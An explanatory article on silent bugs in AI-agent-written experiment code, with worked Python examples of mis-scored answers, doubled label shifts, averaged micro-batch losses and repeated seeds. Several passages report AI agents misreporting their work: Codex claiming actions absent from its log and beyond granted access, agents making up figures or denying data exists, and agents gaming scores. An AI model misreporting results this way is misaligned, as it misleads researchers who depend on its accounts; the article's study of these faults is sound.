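# Silent bugs in experiment code written by AI research agents

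## What is a silent bug in an experiment?

A silent bug is a fault that makes code compute something other than what the experimenter intended, without causing an error message. In an experiment, it usually produces a number, such as an accuracy or a difference between two groups. The number looks like any other result in a table, but it does not measure what the caption describes.

Silent bugs appeared in human-written research code long before language models began writing it. In 2006, the structural biologist Geoffrey Chang discovered a bug in a script for analysing protein structures and retracted five papers from *Science* and other journals, as Buntz (2025) recounts in *Software broke scientific reproducibility. AI hallucinations made it worse*. Language models now write and run a good deal of experiment code, and often nobody reads it line by line.

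### How a research agent works

A research agent is a language model that plans experiments, writes and runs the code, and reports the results with little human help. A language model only produces text, so a wrapper program connects it to a computer. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the wrapper sends the model the task and a record of what has happened so far. The model returns either a final answer or an action, such as a command to run. If it returns an action, the wrapper carries it out, adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the task ends.

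Say someone asks an agent whether a new training method makes a small model better at arithmetic. The agent plans to train one copy with the method and one without, then test both on the same questions. It writes the scripts and runs them. If a script crashes, the agent can read the error message and rewrite the line that caused it. When a script finishes, the agent reads the printed output, which may be only a few lines of numbers. It then either changes something and runs the script again or writes the report.

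Agents can run experiments for a long time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a project from April 2026 in which the AI company gave agents built on its model Claude the open safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents designed every experiment. Over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing, the agents recovered 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. Two human researchers had recovered about 23% in roughly a week. Reading all the code behind the agents' work would be a large project in itself.

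The person mostly sees the end product. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) presents an app that gives scientists figures and manuscripts, each with an auditable history of how the agent made it. The history only helps someone who opens it, and many researchers do little checking. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), a survey of 506 researchers who program with AI, 33.6% regularly used code review and 28.7% regularly used unit tests, small programs that check a piece of code against known answers. Most named ChatGPT as their main tool, and only seven named Claude Code, an agent that edits and runs code itself, so the figures largely describe people who at least had the code on their screens. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that 1,819 academic scientists using ChatGPT followed up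 on its output after about a third of requests. That count includes follow-ups asking it to clarify or revise its output as well as to check it, but misses any checking done outside the chat.

Nobody seems to have a figure for the share of all research code that AI writes. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* found that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). "Led" means that the AI did most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervised, and Claude itself did the grading. Among researchers more widely, data analysis made up 48.1% of Claude Code sessions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), which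 reported on Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), a study of some 207,000 research sessions.

### A clean exit and a wrong number

The following Python script scores a language model on ten multiple-choice questions. The list `correct` holds the right letters and `replies` holds what the model wrote.

```python
correct = ["B", "A", "D", "C", "A",   "B",   "D", "C", "A", "B"]
replies = ["B", "A", "D", "C", "(A)", "(B)", "D", "C", "C", "(B)"]
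hits = [r == c for r, c in zip(replies, correct)]
accuracy = sum(hits) / len(hits)
print(f"accuracy: {accuracy:.0%}")
```

The script exits normally and prints "accuracy: 60%", an ordinary score for a middling model. But the model chose the right letter on nine of the ten questions. In three of those answers it put the letter in brackets, and the script compares the two strings character by character, so "(A)" does not count as "A". If the programmer had misspelled `replies` in the third line, Python would have stopped with an error and printed no accuracy. That crash would have taken a minute to fix and never reached a paper.

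Those five lines are a small harness, the surrounding code that runs an experiment or evaluation, calls the model, collects its outputs and scores them (here the outputs are already collected). Faults can also occur in the software libraries that the experimenter's code relies on. Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021), in *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks*, examined 1,168 closed bug reports about Keras, the part of Google's TensorFlow library that most users use to build neural networks. They found 77 reproducible silent bugs, all in a library that people wrote before research agents existed.

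In one of those reports, a user trained a tiny model to 100% accuracy, saved it to disk, loaded it straight back and measured 50% accuracy. No warning appeared. The program also printed the loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the right answers. The loss was still zero, which is impossible for a model that gets half its answers wrong, so comparing the two numbers would have revealed the problem.

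The figure of 77 is weak evidence of how common such bugs are. Tambon and colleagues included a report only if the framework's developers had acknowledged the bug and a fixed version existed, so the sample could not contain bugs that no user had noticed. Users who do notice something odd may well blame their own code first.

### Why there is often no right answer to compare with

The Keras user caught the fault because they knew the second accuracy should match the first. Software testers call an independent way of knowing the correct output a test oracle. William Howden introduced the term in 1978. In a later passage quoted by the software-testing site DevelopSense, he listed forms an oracle can take, such as tables, hand-calculated values, simulated results and informal descriptions of the design.

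The trouble is that many programs have no oracle, or only a weak one. In their 2015 survey, Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, put this formally. Let *a* be a record of what a tester fed into a program and what came out. An oracle *D* looks at *a* and returns true if the behaviour is acceptable and false if it is not. Behind it stands an imaginary oracle *G*, the ground truth, which always gives the right verdict and which nobody can know in any but the most trivial cases. Two properties then matter:

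- *D* is sound if *D(a)* ⇒ *G(a)*, meaning that whatever it accepts really is correct.
- *D* is complete if *G(a)* ⇒ *D(a)*, meaning that it accepts everything that is correct.

The easiest oracle to apply is whether the program crashed. Barr and colleagues call it an implicit oracle because it relies on general knowledge (crashes are nearly always errors) and doesn't require knowing what the particular program is for. It is also badly unsound. If *D* is "the program did not crash", a silent bug produces a run for which *D(a)* is true and *G(a)* is false. The five-line script is an example, and its bug is easy to spot only because checking the result requires no more than counting to ten.

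Better oracles exist, but they are hard to find for experiments. For a program that squares its input, the specification gives the correct output, which is the input times itself. An experiment's specification describes a procedure but doesn't give the number it should produce, because there would be little reason to run the experiment if someone already knew that number.

When agents rebuild an existing program, people can check the new version's output against the old one's, but a new experiment has no earlier version to check against. *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, by Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues, collects eight case studies of coding agents working on scientific software and reports that the agents were most effective where people could check the result against an external reference. In one project, agents rewrote STAR, a widely used program that maps RNA sequences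 to a genome, in a different programming language. The contributors measured more than 99.8% agreement between the two versions on 10,000 yeast sequences. The agents' own assessments were not reliable evidence that a job was complete, and people remained the main judges of success in seven of the eight projects.

A researcher can sometimes catch a silent bug without knowing the correct result, by checking a relationship that should hold between results. Another Keras bug in the collection of Tambon and colleagues is an example. Keras processes data in batches and reports the average loss over the whole dataset. With three examples and a batch size of two, the first batch has two examples and the second has one. If the average loss is 10 in the first batch and 9 in the second, the correct overall average is (2 × 10 + 1 × 9) / 3, or about 9.67. Keras computed (10 + 9) / 2 = 9.5, which gives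 the single example as much weight as the other two together. Running the program again with a different batch size can reveal the bug, because the average should not depend on how the data is divided. The bug affected only the reported loss, not the training.

Someone has to think of the relationship, though, and where no such check exists, the last oracle is a person who judges whether the output seems right. People can do this without knowing the correct answer. An accuracy of 140% is impossible, and 3% on four-option questions is suspicious because blind guessing would get about 25%, but 60% would not arouse suspicion even if it were wrong.

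### Invented results, cheating and weak designs

Other things can put a wrong or worthless number into a paper, and they call for different remedies.

An agent may report something that never happened. In a case described by Chen and colleagues, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, told a user that it had started the application, opened the browser's developer tools and inspected a request. The log contained no such actions, and the user had never granted access to the tools. Chen and colleagues classify this case as a "silent error", a class that is wider than silent bugs and accounted for 108 of the 255 bugs they studied in four agent tools. An experimenter can catch an invented result by checking the log. That check doesn't catch a silent bug, because the code really did produce the output in the log. Rerunning the code doesn't help either, since the five-line script would still print 60%.

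In deliberate cheating, the code is real, it was actually run, and it works as planned. An agent told to raise the score might copy the right letters into `replies`. Sometimes a reader cannot tell from the code alone whether a fault is deliberate. A line that discards every bracketed reply could be careless handling of odd formats or a way to drop awkward questions. The direction of the error helps a little, because cheating normally inflates the result, while a bug can raise or lower it. The bug in the script lowered the model's score by thirty points.

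A poorly designed experiment can have correct code. Suppose the programmer strips out the brackets and the script prints the correct 90%. With only ten questions, the standard error (the typical size of the chance variation in such a score) is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10), or about 9.5 percentage points. An error that large makes it hard to distinguish a good model from a fair one. Debugging can't reduce it, but adding questions would.

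### Wrong by which standard?

Silent bugs are most often confused with method-code mismatch, a difference between the procedure a paper describes and the one its code carries out. The two overlap because whether code is wrong depends on the standard used to judge it. Tambon and colleagues relied on the judgement of the framework's developers, but some cases were still arguable. In one, a user stored the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves a model's weights, in a variable and later set that variable to zero. The weights should have stopped changing but did not. The user had not followed the recommended method, so Tambon and colleagues conceded that "one could argue the mistake is on the user end". They still counted the case because Keras gave no warning and the documentation did not forbid what the user had done.

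Experiment code has no framework developers to define correct behavior, so it has to be judged against the researcher's intention and the text of the paper, which can disagree. Suppose the paper built on the five-line script states that a reply counts as correct only if it exactly matches the reference letter, which is what the code checks. If the researcher wanted to know how often the model gives the right answer in the required format, 60% is right and there is no bug. If the researcher wanted to know whether the model knows the answers, 60% is wrong, and the script has a silent bug even though it matches the paper. If somebody then fixes the bug by stripping the brackets, gets 90%, and forgets to update the paper, the score measures what the researcher intended, but the paper misdescribes how the code computed it.

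An auditor who compares papers with their code would flag the 90% version and pass the 60% one. Audits usually rely on this comparison because the auditor can read the paper but can't know what the researcher intended. Their counts can therefore include harmless discrepancies and omit bugs that the paper accurately describes. Research agents make the intention even harder to recover. The person may have written one sentence of instructions and never thought about brackets, in which case the agent chose the scoring rule and also wrote its description.

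## What do these bugs look like, and how far do they shift a result?

The bracket bug in the five-line script lowered a model's score by thirty points. Other silent bugs shift a result too little to measure, and a few give a mediocre model a perfect score. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) sorts such bugs by symptom into nine types, including wrong outputs and wrong gradients. That suits people who test libraries, but an experimenter often has no symptom to go on, so it is more practical to follow an experiment from start to finish, through the labels, the loss, the metric, the random numbers and the code that handles failures.

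### Labels shifted twice

A language model trains by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. At each position the loss compares the model's prediction with the token one place further along, so some piece of code has to shift the list of correct answers, the labels, one place to the left. In Transformers, a library from the company Hugging Face, the loss function does this itself, and the programmer only has to pass it a copy of the input. Someone who doesn't know that may shift the labels first:

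```python
labels = input_ids.roll(-1, dims=1)           # shift left by hand
labels[:, -1] = -100                          # no token follows the last one
loss = model(input_ids, labels=labels).loss   # the library shifts again
```

For a text of eight tokens, numbered 1 to 8, the labels change as follows (the loss ignores any position marked -100):

```
input                        1   2   3   4   5   6     7     8
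after the manual shift       2   3   4   5   6   7     8  -100
after the library's shift    3   4   5   6   7   8  -100  -100
```

After token 1, the model has to predict token 3. The loss still falls during training, because the word after next is partly predictable too. Suppose that in a toy language two tokens are equally likely to follow any given token, and four different tokens are equally likely one step later. The best possible loss is then ln 2 ≈ 0.69 for the next token and ln 4 ≈ 1.39 for the one after it. An untrained model that gives equal probability to 50,000 tokens starts at ln 50,000 ≈ 10.8. With the bug, the loss drops from 10.8 to about 1.4 and levels off, in a curve of the usual shape. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss for real text, so a researcher can't tell from the final loss that it is too high. The loss on held-back text also looks fine if the same function computes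 it.

Reading some generated text would expose the bug, because a model trained this way on counting would continue "1, 2, 3" with 5. An agent that prints only the loss would not see this.

The same sort of mistake can be almost harmless in a slightly different setting. *Arctic Long Sequence Training* (2025) describes a case in which a programmer splits a long text between two processors and each one shifts the labels for its own half. The first half ends with token 4, and its processor has no token 5 to use as the next label, so token 5 is never used as a target. An eight-token text loses one of its seven targets this way. If eight processors shared a million-token text, it would lose seven targets out of roughly a million. The paper's fix was to change the library so that it also accepts labels the user has already shifted, which means a programmer now has to know which kind a given argument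 expects.

Picking the wrong rows from a table is a more ordinary indexing fault, and agents often make it when they have to guess what the rows are called. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026), agents wrote scripts to retrieve figures from Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office. In the worst condition, where agents had to guess the codes, 46 of the 71 outputs from scripts that ran (64.8%) were wrong. Agents used the wrong filter in 39 cases, for example by returning the figure for women when the question was about everyone. In the other three conditions, agents had metadata with the right codes and made this error two to four times per condition. Even in the best of these, 18 of 87 outputs (20.7%) were wrong. The researchers could count these errors because Eurostat publishes the right answers.

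### An average of averages

Training on many examples at once takes a lot of memory. Programmers can reduce the memory needed with gradient accumulation. They split a batch into micro-batches, compute the gradient (the direction in which to adjust the model's weights) for each, add up the gradients and only then update the model. According to Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation*, four micro-batches of eight examples give an effective batch size of 32. The result should match that of a single batch of 32.

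It does not if the code averages the loss within each micro-batch and then averages those averages. Suppose one micro-batch has 10 tokens with a loss of 2.0 each and another has 90 tokens with a loss of 1.0 each:

```python
batches = [[2.0] * 10, [1.0] * 90]
wrong = sum(sum(b) / len(b) for b in batches) / len(batches)          # 1.50
right = sum(sum(b) for b in batches) / sum(len(b) for b in batches)   # 1.10
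```

With 10 tokens at a mean loss of 2.0 in the short micro-batch and 90 at 1.0 in the long one, the correct mean is (10 × 2.0 + 90 × 1.0) / 100 = 1.10. The mean of means is (2.0 + 1.0) / 2 = 1.50, which is 36% too high. The Keras bug with batch averages of 10 and 9 was the same mistake, but it affected only the displayed loss, while this one also affects the gradients. Every token should have a weight of 1/100, but tokens in the short micro-batch get 1/2 × 1/10 = 1/20, five times the correct weight, and those in the long one get 1/2 × 1/90 = 1/180, a little over half the correct weight. The model therefore gives too much weight to text that comes in short pieces.

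If *m* is the number of tokens in a micro-batch and *ℓ* its mean loss, the size of the error is

mean of means − correct mean = −Cov(*m*, *ℓ*) / (average *m*).

In the example, the covariance is −20 and the average length is 50, so the error is +0.4. When all the micro-batches have the same length, the covariance is zero and the bug doesn't affect the loss, so a test with equal-length micro-batches would pass.

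This bug was in public, human-written training libraries for years. One developer reported it in 2021, and Benjamin Marie rediscovered it in October 2024. Days later, the developers of Unsloth, a library for adapting language models, explained it in *Bugs in LLM Training* (Daniel and Michael, 2024). They trained with an effective batch size of 16, split in ways ranging from one batch of 16 to sixteen batches of one. The training loss should have been the same for every split, but it was higher the more they divided the batch.

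The gap had persisted when researchers accumulated the gradients in a more precise number format, which counted against the popular explanation that it came from rounding error in adding many small numbers. Daniel and Michael then removed the division by token count, and the loss curves coincided. The fix is to count the tokens in the whole batch first and divide by that total. Within two days of the post, Daniel and Michael were working with Hugging Face to repair its training code.

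They also offered a proof that the bug always makes the loss too high for two micro-batches of two texts. The proof assumes every text has the same total loss, so longer texts have a lower loss per token. Real data may not follow this pattern. If the 10 tokens in the example had a loss of 1.0 and the 90 tokens a loss of 2.0, the correct mean would be 1.90, but the mean of means would still be 1.50, which is too low.

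It is unclear how much the bug damaged published results. Daniel and Michael compared the weights of models trained with and without gradient accumulation and found a distance of 0.0196, rising to 0.0286 with more accumulation steps. They attributed only 0.0068 to rounding. So the bug changed the models, but the post has no measurements of whether they got worse at any task.

*Fix shared loss gradient accumulation* describes a related fault in DeepSpeed, another widely used training library. Part of the loss could bypass the step that divides by the number of micro-batches, so with four micro-batches that part of the gradient would be four times too large. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to search PyTorch, the library on which much of this software runs, and found 31 silent bugs. Of these, 74% had been there for more than three years.

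The simplest mistake with accumulated gradients is to forget to clear them. PyTorch adds each new gradient to the old ones until the code resets them. If every batch gives the same gradient *g*, the updates without a reset use *g*, then 2*g*, then 3*g*, as if the learning rate kept rising. Textbook bugs like this may no longer trouble AI agents much. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an agent build benchmarks for other agents. An AI reviewer objected to a task with this bug because the models attempting it had probably memorised the answer.

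### A good score from the wrong metric

Suppose a researcher tests a filter on 90 harmless messages and 10 toxic ones, and the filter labels everything harmless. It gets 90 of 90 right in one class and 0 of 10 in the other. Its accuracy is 90%. Its recall for a class is the share of that class's examples that it labels correctly, which is 100% for harmless messages and 0% for toxic ones. The mean is 50%, no better than tossing a coin. In scikit-learn, a standard machine-learning library, the two results differ by one word:

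```python
truth = ["harmless"] * 90 + ["toxic"] * 10
predicted = ["harmless"] * 100
recall_score(truth, predicted, average="micro")   # 0.90
recall_score(truth, predicted, average="macro")   # 0.50
```

Either option can be correct, but it is a bug to report a "micro" score, which pools all the messages, under a table heading that means an average over classes. A reader would have no reason to doubt a toxicity filter that scores 90%, and the function's name matches the heading.

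The gap is large for real classifiers as well. *Position* (Gilda and Gilda, 2026) cites an earlier toxicity study with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 88.76% when pooled over examples and 67.98% when averaged over classes. Both figures were legitimate, but a script that computed the first and labelled it as the second would overstate the score by almost 21 points.

A function call that looks correct can also compute a metric wrongly. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that an AI agent wrote during a competition to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, or whether they would call it a tie. The metric was log loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better, and zero means the model gave the right answer a probability of 1 every time.

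The agent's code stored the right answers as names, such as "winner_model_b", while a comment beside the line described them as 0, 1 and 2. It then passed 0, 1 and 2 to the log-loss function as the possible labels. None of the names matched these labels, so the function returned 0.0 whatever the predictions were. Hambardzumyan and colleagues demonstrate this with three predictions that each give the true outcome a probability of 0.3. The correct log loss is −ln 0.3 ≈ 1.20, worse than the 1.10 from giving all three outcomes equal chances.

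A person would probably distrust a perfect score at predicting human taste, but the agent was working inside an automatic search that kept whichever program scored best. The search took this one as its best candidate, and no legitimate program could have displaced it. Hambardzumyan and colleagues' own system avoids the problem by scoring every program in a separate environment, with code that the agent doesn't control.

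### Random numbers that repeat

Image-training code often crops or flips each picture at random so that the model rarely meets the same version twice. To save time, several worker processes prepare pictures in parallel. On Linux a new worker usually starts as a copy of the main program, and the copy includes the state of the random-number generator in NumPy, Python's main numerical library. Unless someone gives each worker a new seed, the number that sets a generator's starting point, they all produce the same sequence. A few lines imitate four such workers:

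```python
import numpy as np
state = np.random.RandomState(0).get_state()
draws = []
for worker in range(4):
    rng = np.random.RandomState()
    rng.set_state(state)                  # every worker starts from the same state
    draws.extend(rng.random_sample(250))
print(len(draws), len(set(draws)))        # 1000 250
```

Only 250 of the 1,000 draws are distinct. The crops look random to the researcher, and each worker's output would pass a test of randomness on its own. The repetition shows up only when someone compares the outputs of different workers.

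Tanel Pärnamaa's April 2021 survey of public code, *Using PyTorch + NumPy? You're making a mistake*, described the fault as a bug in thousands of open-source machine-learning projects. Agents had no part in this one either. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called it "super common" and added that bugs in deep learning "silently make results slightly worse". The blog post *the quest for prng* quotes him but argues that the behaviour is a feature. It has a point, because NumPy and the copying of processes both worked as designed. The code was wrong only in that it didn't give users the fresh random numbers they wanted.

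PyTorch changed the default in version 1.9. Its release notes show two workers each drawing two numbers per pass, over two passes through the data. Before the change, both workers drew 340 and 7512 on both passes, so the eight draws produced only two distinct numbers. After the change, all eight differed. Repetition between passes is arguably worse than repetition between workers, because a model that trains for 100 passes then gets the same crop of each picture 100 times.

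The change does not affect code that already sets the NumPy seed in each worker. That is fine if the code follows the example in PyTorch's documentation, which derives a different seed for every worker. But if the code sets the seed to 42 in all of them, perhaps for reproducibility, the workers still draw the same random numbers.

How far this shifts a result depends on what the random numbers are for. In image training, the pictures still differ, so the loss of variety usually has little effect. The repetition matters more in a simulation that averages 1,000 random draws. The standard error should be σ/√250, but the usual formula gives σ/√1,000, so the error bars are half as wide as they should be.

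Repeated seeds do more harm when they affect whole training runs. Researchers train a model several times with different seeds to find out how much of a result is luck. The following line is meant to do that:

```python
scores = [train(seed=config.seed) for seed in range(5)]
```

A loop meant to run five seeds counts from 0 to 4, but the call inside it uses `config.seed`, which never changes. All five runs score something like 71.3, and the table shows an unusually stable "71.3 ± 0.0 (5 seeds)". On GPUs, small differences in the order of calculations can make the scores vary by a tenth of a point or so, which looks more natural than no variation at all.

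Suppose scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points. The mean over five different seeds would have a standard error of 2/√5 ≈ 0.9 points. If a bug makes the script run the same seed five times, the mean still has a standard error of 2 points, but the table shows an error of zero. Two equally good methods run through this script will typically differ by about 2√2 ≈ 2.8 points, and the higher score will look like a clear win.

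*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compared training recipes on a benchmark of 1,000 questions, where the choice of questions alone implies an error of ±3.4 points. Later runs with different seeds showed that the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large. The paper concludes that it had been reporting differences too small for its measurements to resolve.

Identical scores don't prove there is a bug, though. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had agents write thousands of small programs to classify tables of data and ran each with three seeds. Depending on the group, 69–83% of the programs that completed all their runs had the same accuracy every time. The programs started from a learning method that uses little randomness, and test sets can be small. In one typical case with 160 test items, twelve separate programs all got between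 138 and 140 right, so seeds had little room to make a difference.

Seeds can also overlap when the code computes them from a formula. If the seed is ten times the experiment number plus the repeat number, then repeat 10 of experiment 0 and repeat 0 of experiment 1 both get seed 10. An audit in *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (2026) found 558 seeds that each appeared in two to four records, so supposedly separate control runs used the same shuffles and noise. No single test reused a seed, so the overlap affects only comparisons between tests.

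*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) gives a rare measurement of how far a shared random seed can shift a result. The experiment restored saved copies of a running process and checked whether they went on to behave like the original. Because all 24 test cases used the same seed, they contained only four distinct random runs. The copies diverged from the original in 18 cases by one measure and in all 24 by another. When each case got its own seed, those numbers fell to 9 and 20.

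Sometimes an experiment has fewer runs than it appears to. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) examines an AI research system's claim that appeared to rest on three seeds. The percentages were right, but the control had run only once, so chance variation in that run affected all three comparisons.

### Failures that become data

Nobody wants one bad example to stop an overnight experiment, so programmers often catch errors and carry on:

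```python
def score(task):
    try:
        return run(task)     # 1 if the model solves the task, 0 if not
    except Exception:
        return 0             # a crash now counts as a wrong answer
```

Suppose that 20 of 100 tasks crash because the machine runs out of memory, and the model solves 60 of the other 80. This function counts the crashes as failures and gives a score of 60%. A version that leaves out the crashed tasks gives 60/80 = 75%, and a version that defaults to success gives 80%. All three scores look plausible, and the researcher sees only one of them. The correct score is between 60% and 80%, and finding it requires rerunning the 20 tasks.

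The version that counts crashes as successes may sound too silly to exist, but Gilda and Gilda found it in their own harness, 3,700 lines of code for comparing AI agents on machine-learning research tasks. One part was in Python and another in the language Go. A default value in one part hid the verdict that the other had computed, and the harness recorded every script failure as a success. In miniature, the fault might look like this:

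```python
def record(run_id, verdict="success"):
    database.save(run_id, verdict)

record(run_id)     # the real verdict was "failure", but nobody passed it on
```

With such a fault, a method whose scripts fail 5% of the time and one whose scripts fail 30% of the time both appear to run perfectly. Unit tests, integration tests (which run the parts together), and looking at the output all missed the bug. Gilda and Gilda found it only by going through the database. They don't report how far it shifted their scores.

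Automatic retries have a similar effect. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) describes a harness that reran a task up to five times after any error, each time with a new seed, and kept the last attempt. A system that hits an error half the time would fail all five attempts only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵), so it would look 97% reliable. The researchers set the attempt limit to one and added a check that stops the program if a later version of the harness renames that setting. They also found that when one of the agent's tools failed, the same software gave the agent an empty result instead of the error message. This did not change their measurements, which relied on the state of the system afterwards, but it could make an agent's behaviour look stranger than it was.

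A failure in the harness can also lower a model's score. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, converted more than 80 agent benchmarks to a common format and then had people review the hardest tasks. In four of these, all from the GAIA2 benchmark, the scoring code waited for simulated events that the converted version never triggered. Every attempt therefore ran out of time, whatever the agent did, and in a table of results the tasks would simply look very hard.

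Many online data services return zero rows instead of an error when they don't recognise a search term, so the failure looks like a valid result when it reaches the experimenter's code. *SilentProbe* (2026) ran agents on such services 192 times, and 94 runs ended with zero rows. The agent tried another term in only 11 of those, and none of the retries found any data. One agent tried "information_security" and then "security" and got nothing both times, because it had no way to learn which words the service used. Most of the answers included some caution, but in 41% of these silent failures the agent reported that something didn't exist when it did, and in 12% it made up a figure.

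Fixing a crash can also produce a silent bug. In one condition of *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, agents saw the error message and could repair their script in 20 runs. All 20 repaired scripts ran without crashing, but only 14 gave the right number. Agents that wrote a new script without seeing the error message did about as well, with 10 of 15 scripts giving the right number.

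### Which way the errors point

The table sorts the worked examples by what they do to a reported result.

| Direction | Fault | Reported | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflating | Pooled recall in place of the class average | 90% | 50% |
| Inflating | Log loss that matches no labels | 0.0 | 1.20 |
| Inflating | Crashes recorded as successes | 80% | 60–80% |
| Deflating | Labels shifted twice | loss of 1.39 | loss of 0.69 |
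| Deflating | Crashes recorded as wrong answers | 60% | 60–80% |
| Either | Mean of micro-batch means | loss of 1.50 | loss of 1.10 |
| Noise | One seed run five times | ± 0.0 | ± 2.0 |
| Noise | Four workers with one random state | 1,000 draws | 250 distinct draws |

Bugs that make it into a paper would be more likely to raise scores than lower them, even if bugs in general did both equally often. For example, an agent might write 20 versions of a program, each with a true score of 60%. One bug adds ten points to one version, and another takes ten points off a second. The agent keeps the best version and reports 70%, discarding the version with the deflating bug. Hambardzumyan and colleagues cite earlier work in which choosing the final program by its true test score, instead of the score the agent had been using, raised the share of runs that won a competition medal by 9–13 percentage points.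 Bugs are only one reason for that gap, as agents also game their scores and some programs score well by luck.

Luck alone can measurably inflate a result. In experiments by Ning and colleagues, the winning programs beat the baseline by an average of 0.48 points in one setup and 0.80 in the other. When agents implemented the same ideas again from scratch, the gains were 0.10 and 0.35.

People who build benchmarks look for tasks that no model can solve. This favors bugs that lower scores, because a task with broken scoring code can also appear unsolvable. Shi and colleagues rejected roughly a third of their hardest candidate tasks as broken. Errors that lower scores are especially harmful in tests for dangerous abilities, where a faulty answer parser can make a model look safe.

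Most experiments compare two things, so a bug's effect also depends on which side has it. If both scripts shift the labels twice, both models get worse, but their ranking may not change. If only the baseline's script has the bug, a new method with no real benefit can look like a large improvement. If only the new method's script has it, the researcher will probably conclude that the idea doesn't work and move on.

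## What happens when the tested change never takes effect?

A new method can also look useless because the script never applies it. An intervention is the change whose effect an experimenter wants to measure, such as a new loss, a different prompt or an extra tool. If a bug keeps the intervention from reaching the computation, the experiment compares the baseline with itself, and the two scores come out close together. Most new ideas don't make much difference, so this result is unlikely to raise suspicion.

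### How a change gets lost

A script can accept a setting and then ignore it. This one offers label smoothing, a training technique that discourages a model from being overconfident:

```python
parser.add_argument("--label-smoothing", type=float, default=0.0)
args = parser.parse_args()
loss_fn = torch.nn.CrossEntropyLoss()     # never looks at args.label_smoothing
```

Someone who runs the training script with `--label-smoothing 0.1` gets no error, and a log of the settings will show 0.1, but the loss function still uses its default of zero.

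The setting can also disappear in software that the experimenter didn't write. *ClinicalBench* (2026) describes a case in Ollama, a program for running language models locally. Qwen 3.5's documentation recommends a repetition penalty, but Ollama silently discarded it when the model's thinking mode was on. The model could then reason in endless loops, which are at least easy to see. *Testing Conversation Preservation Across LLM APIs* (2026) measured the effect of losing information between different model providers' interfaces. Losing the text at the end of a user's message changed the outcome from 30 of 30 trials to none of 30. Losing a sampling setting called top-k changed nothing on prompts where that setting didn't matter, so comparing outputs on those prompts would not have revealed the loss.

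A prompt can reach the model with essential text missing. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), the main pipeline included the answer choices in multiple-choice questions, but the data loader for another set of tests left them out. The result looked like a finding until the researchers traced it to this formatting difference. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that a server may cut off the end of a prompt that is too long, so that the question never reaches the model.

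A default setting can also remove the text a model is supposed to learn from. Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Mostly Reading*, trained a separate adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies a large model, for each of 150 Wikipedia articles. Each training example contained the article, then a question, then the answer. By default, the training library kept only the first 1,024 tokens of each example, so for 44% of the articles, every example lost its entire answer. Adapters trained without the article then scored 0.168 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than adapters trained with it. Raising the limit to 2,048 tokens reversed the result, and the adapters trained without the article scored 0.049 lower.

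An adapter may do nothing. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, found a public adapter, supposedly for writing code, whose total change to the model's weights had a size of 0.02, compared with 1.07 to 16.62 for four working adapters. Applying it changed the model's calculations by no more than rounding error. In another case, from *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026), a program trained both an adapter and the model underneath it but saved only the adapter, so the evaluation left out the changes to the underlying model.

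Researchers who study a model's internals often add a steering vector, a list of numbers that pushes the model's activations in a chosen direction. They do this with a hook, a function that PyTorch calls whenever data passes through a particular part of the model:

```python
def steer(module, inputs, output):
    output = output + strength * vector     # a new tensor that nobody receives
model.layers[20].mlp.register_forward_hook(steer)
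```

PyTorch replaces a module's output only if the hook returns a new one, so a hook that lacks the line `return output` leaves the original output in place. A hook can also be in the wrong place. The steering method in *VERS* (2026) runs in vLLM, a program that serves models quickly and keeps two parts of the signal in separate tensors. According to the paper's appendix, the hook has to edit their sum. Even a working hook can have little effect if the model's next step counteracts it. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), a vector at layer 24 of a mathematics model did worse than those at neighbouring layers because the next layer began by normalising its input. Inserting the vector after the normalisation largely restored the effect.

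The optimiser updates only the parameters that the code passes to it and leaves unfrozen. *torchtest2* (2026) reproduces a bug in which a programmer wanted to train a new final layer on top of a frozen network but froze the new layer too, so only some parameters that rescale the signal could still change. A falling loss doesn't rule out this kind of fault. *Plumbline* (2026) found 32 silent problems in training software, at least 16 of them in runs that had passed their convergence checks.

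### How much of the effect remains

Many interventions reach only some cases, especially when an agent decides whether to use them. An agent skill, for example, is a file of instructions for a type of task, which the agent chooses whether to open after seeing its name and a short description. In *mimeo* (2026), agents opened an installed skill in 5 of 16 runs. *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) offered the same skills to two models in the same harness. GPT-5.5 used them in all 40 audits and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in none. Guidance to use a tool may not help. In *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), an agent made no memory calls in 114 turns, although it had a memory tool with four relevant notes stored in it and guidance to use it.

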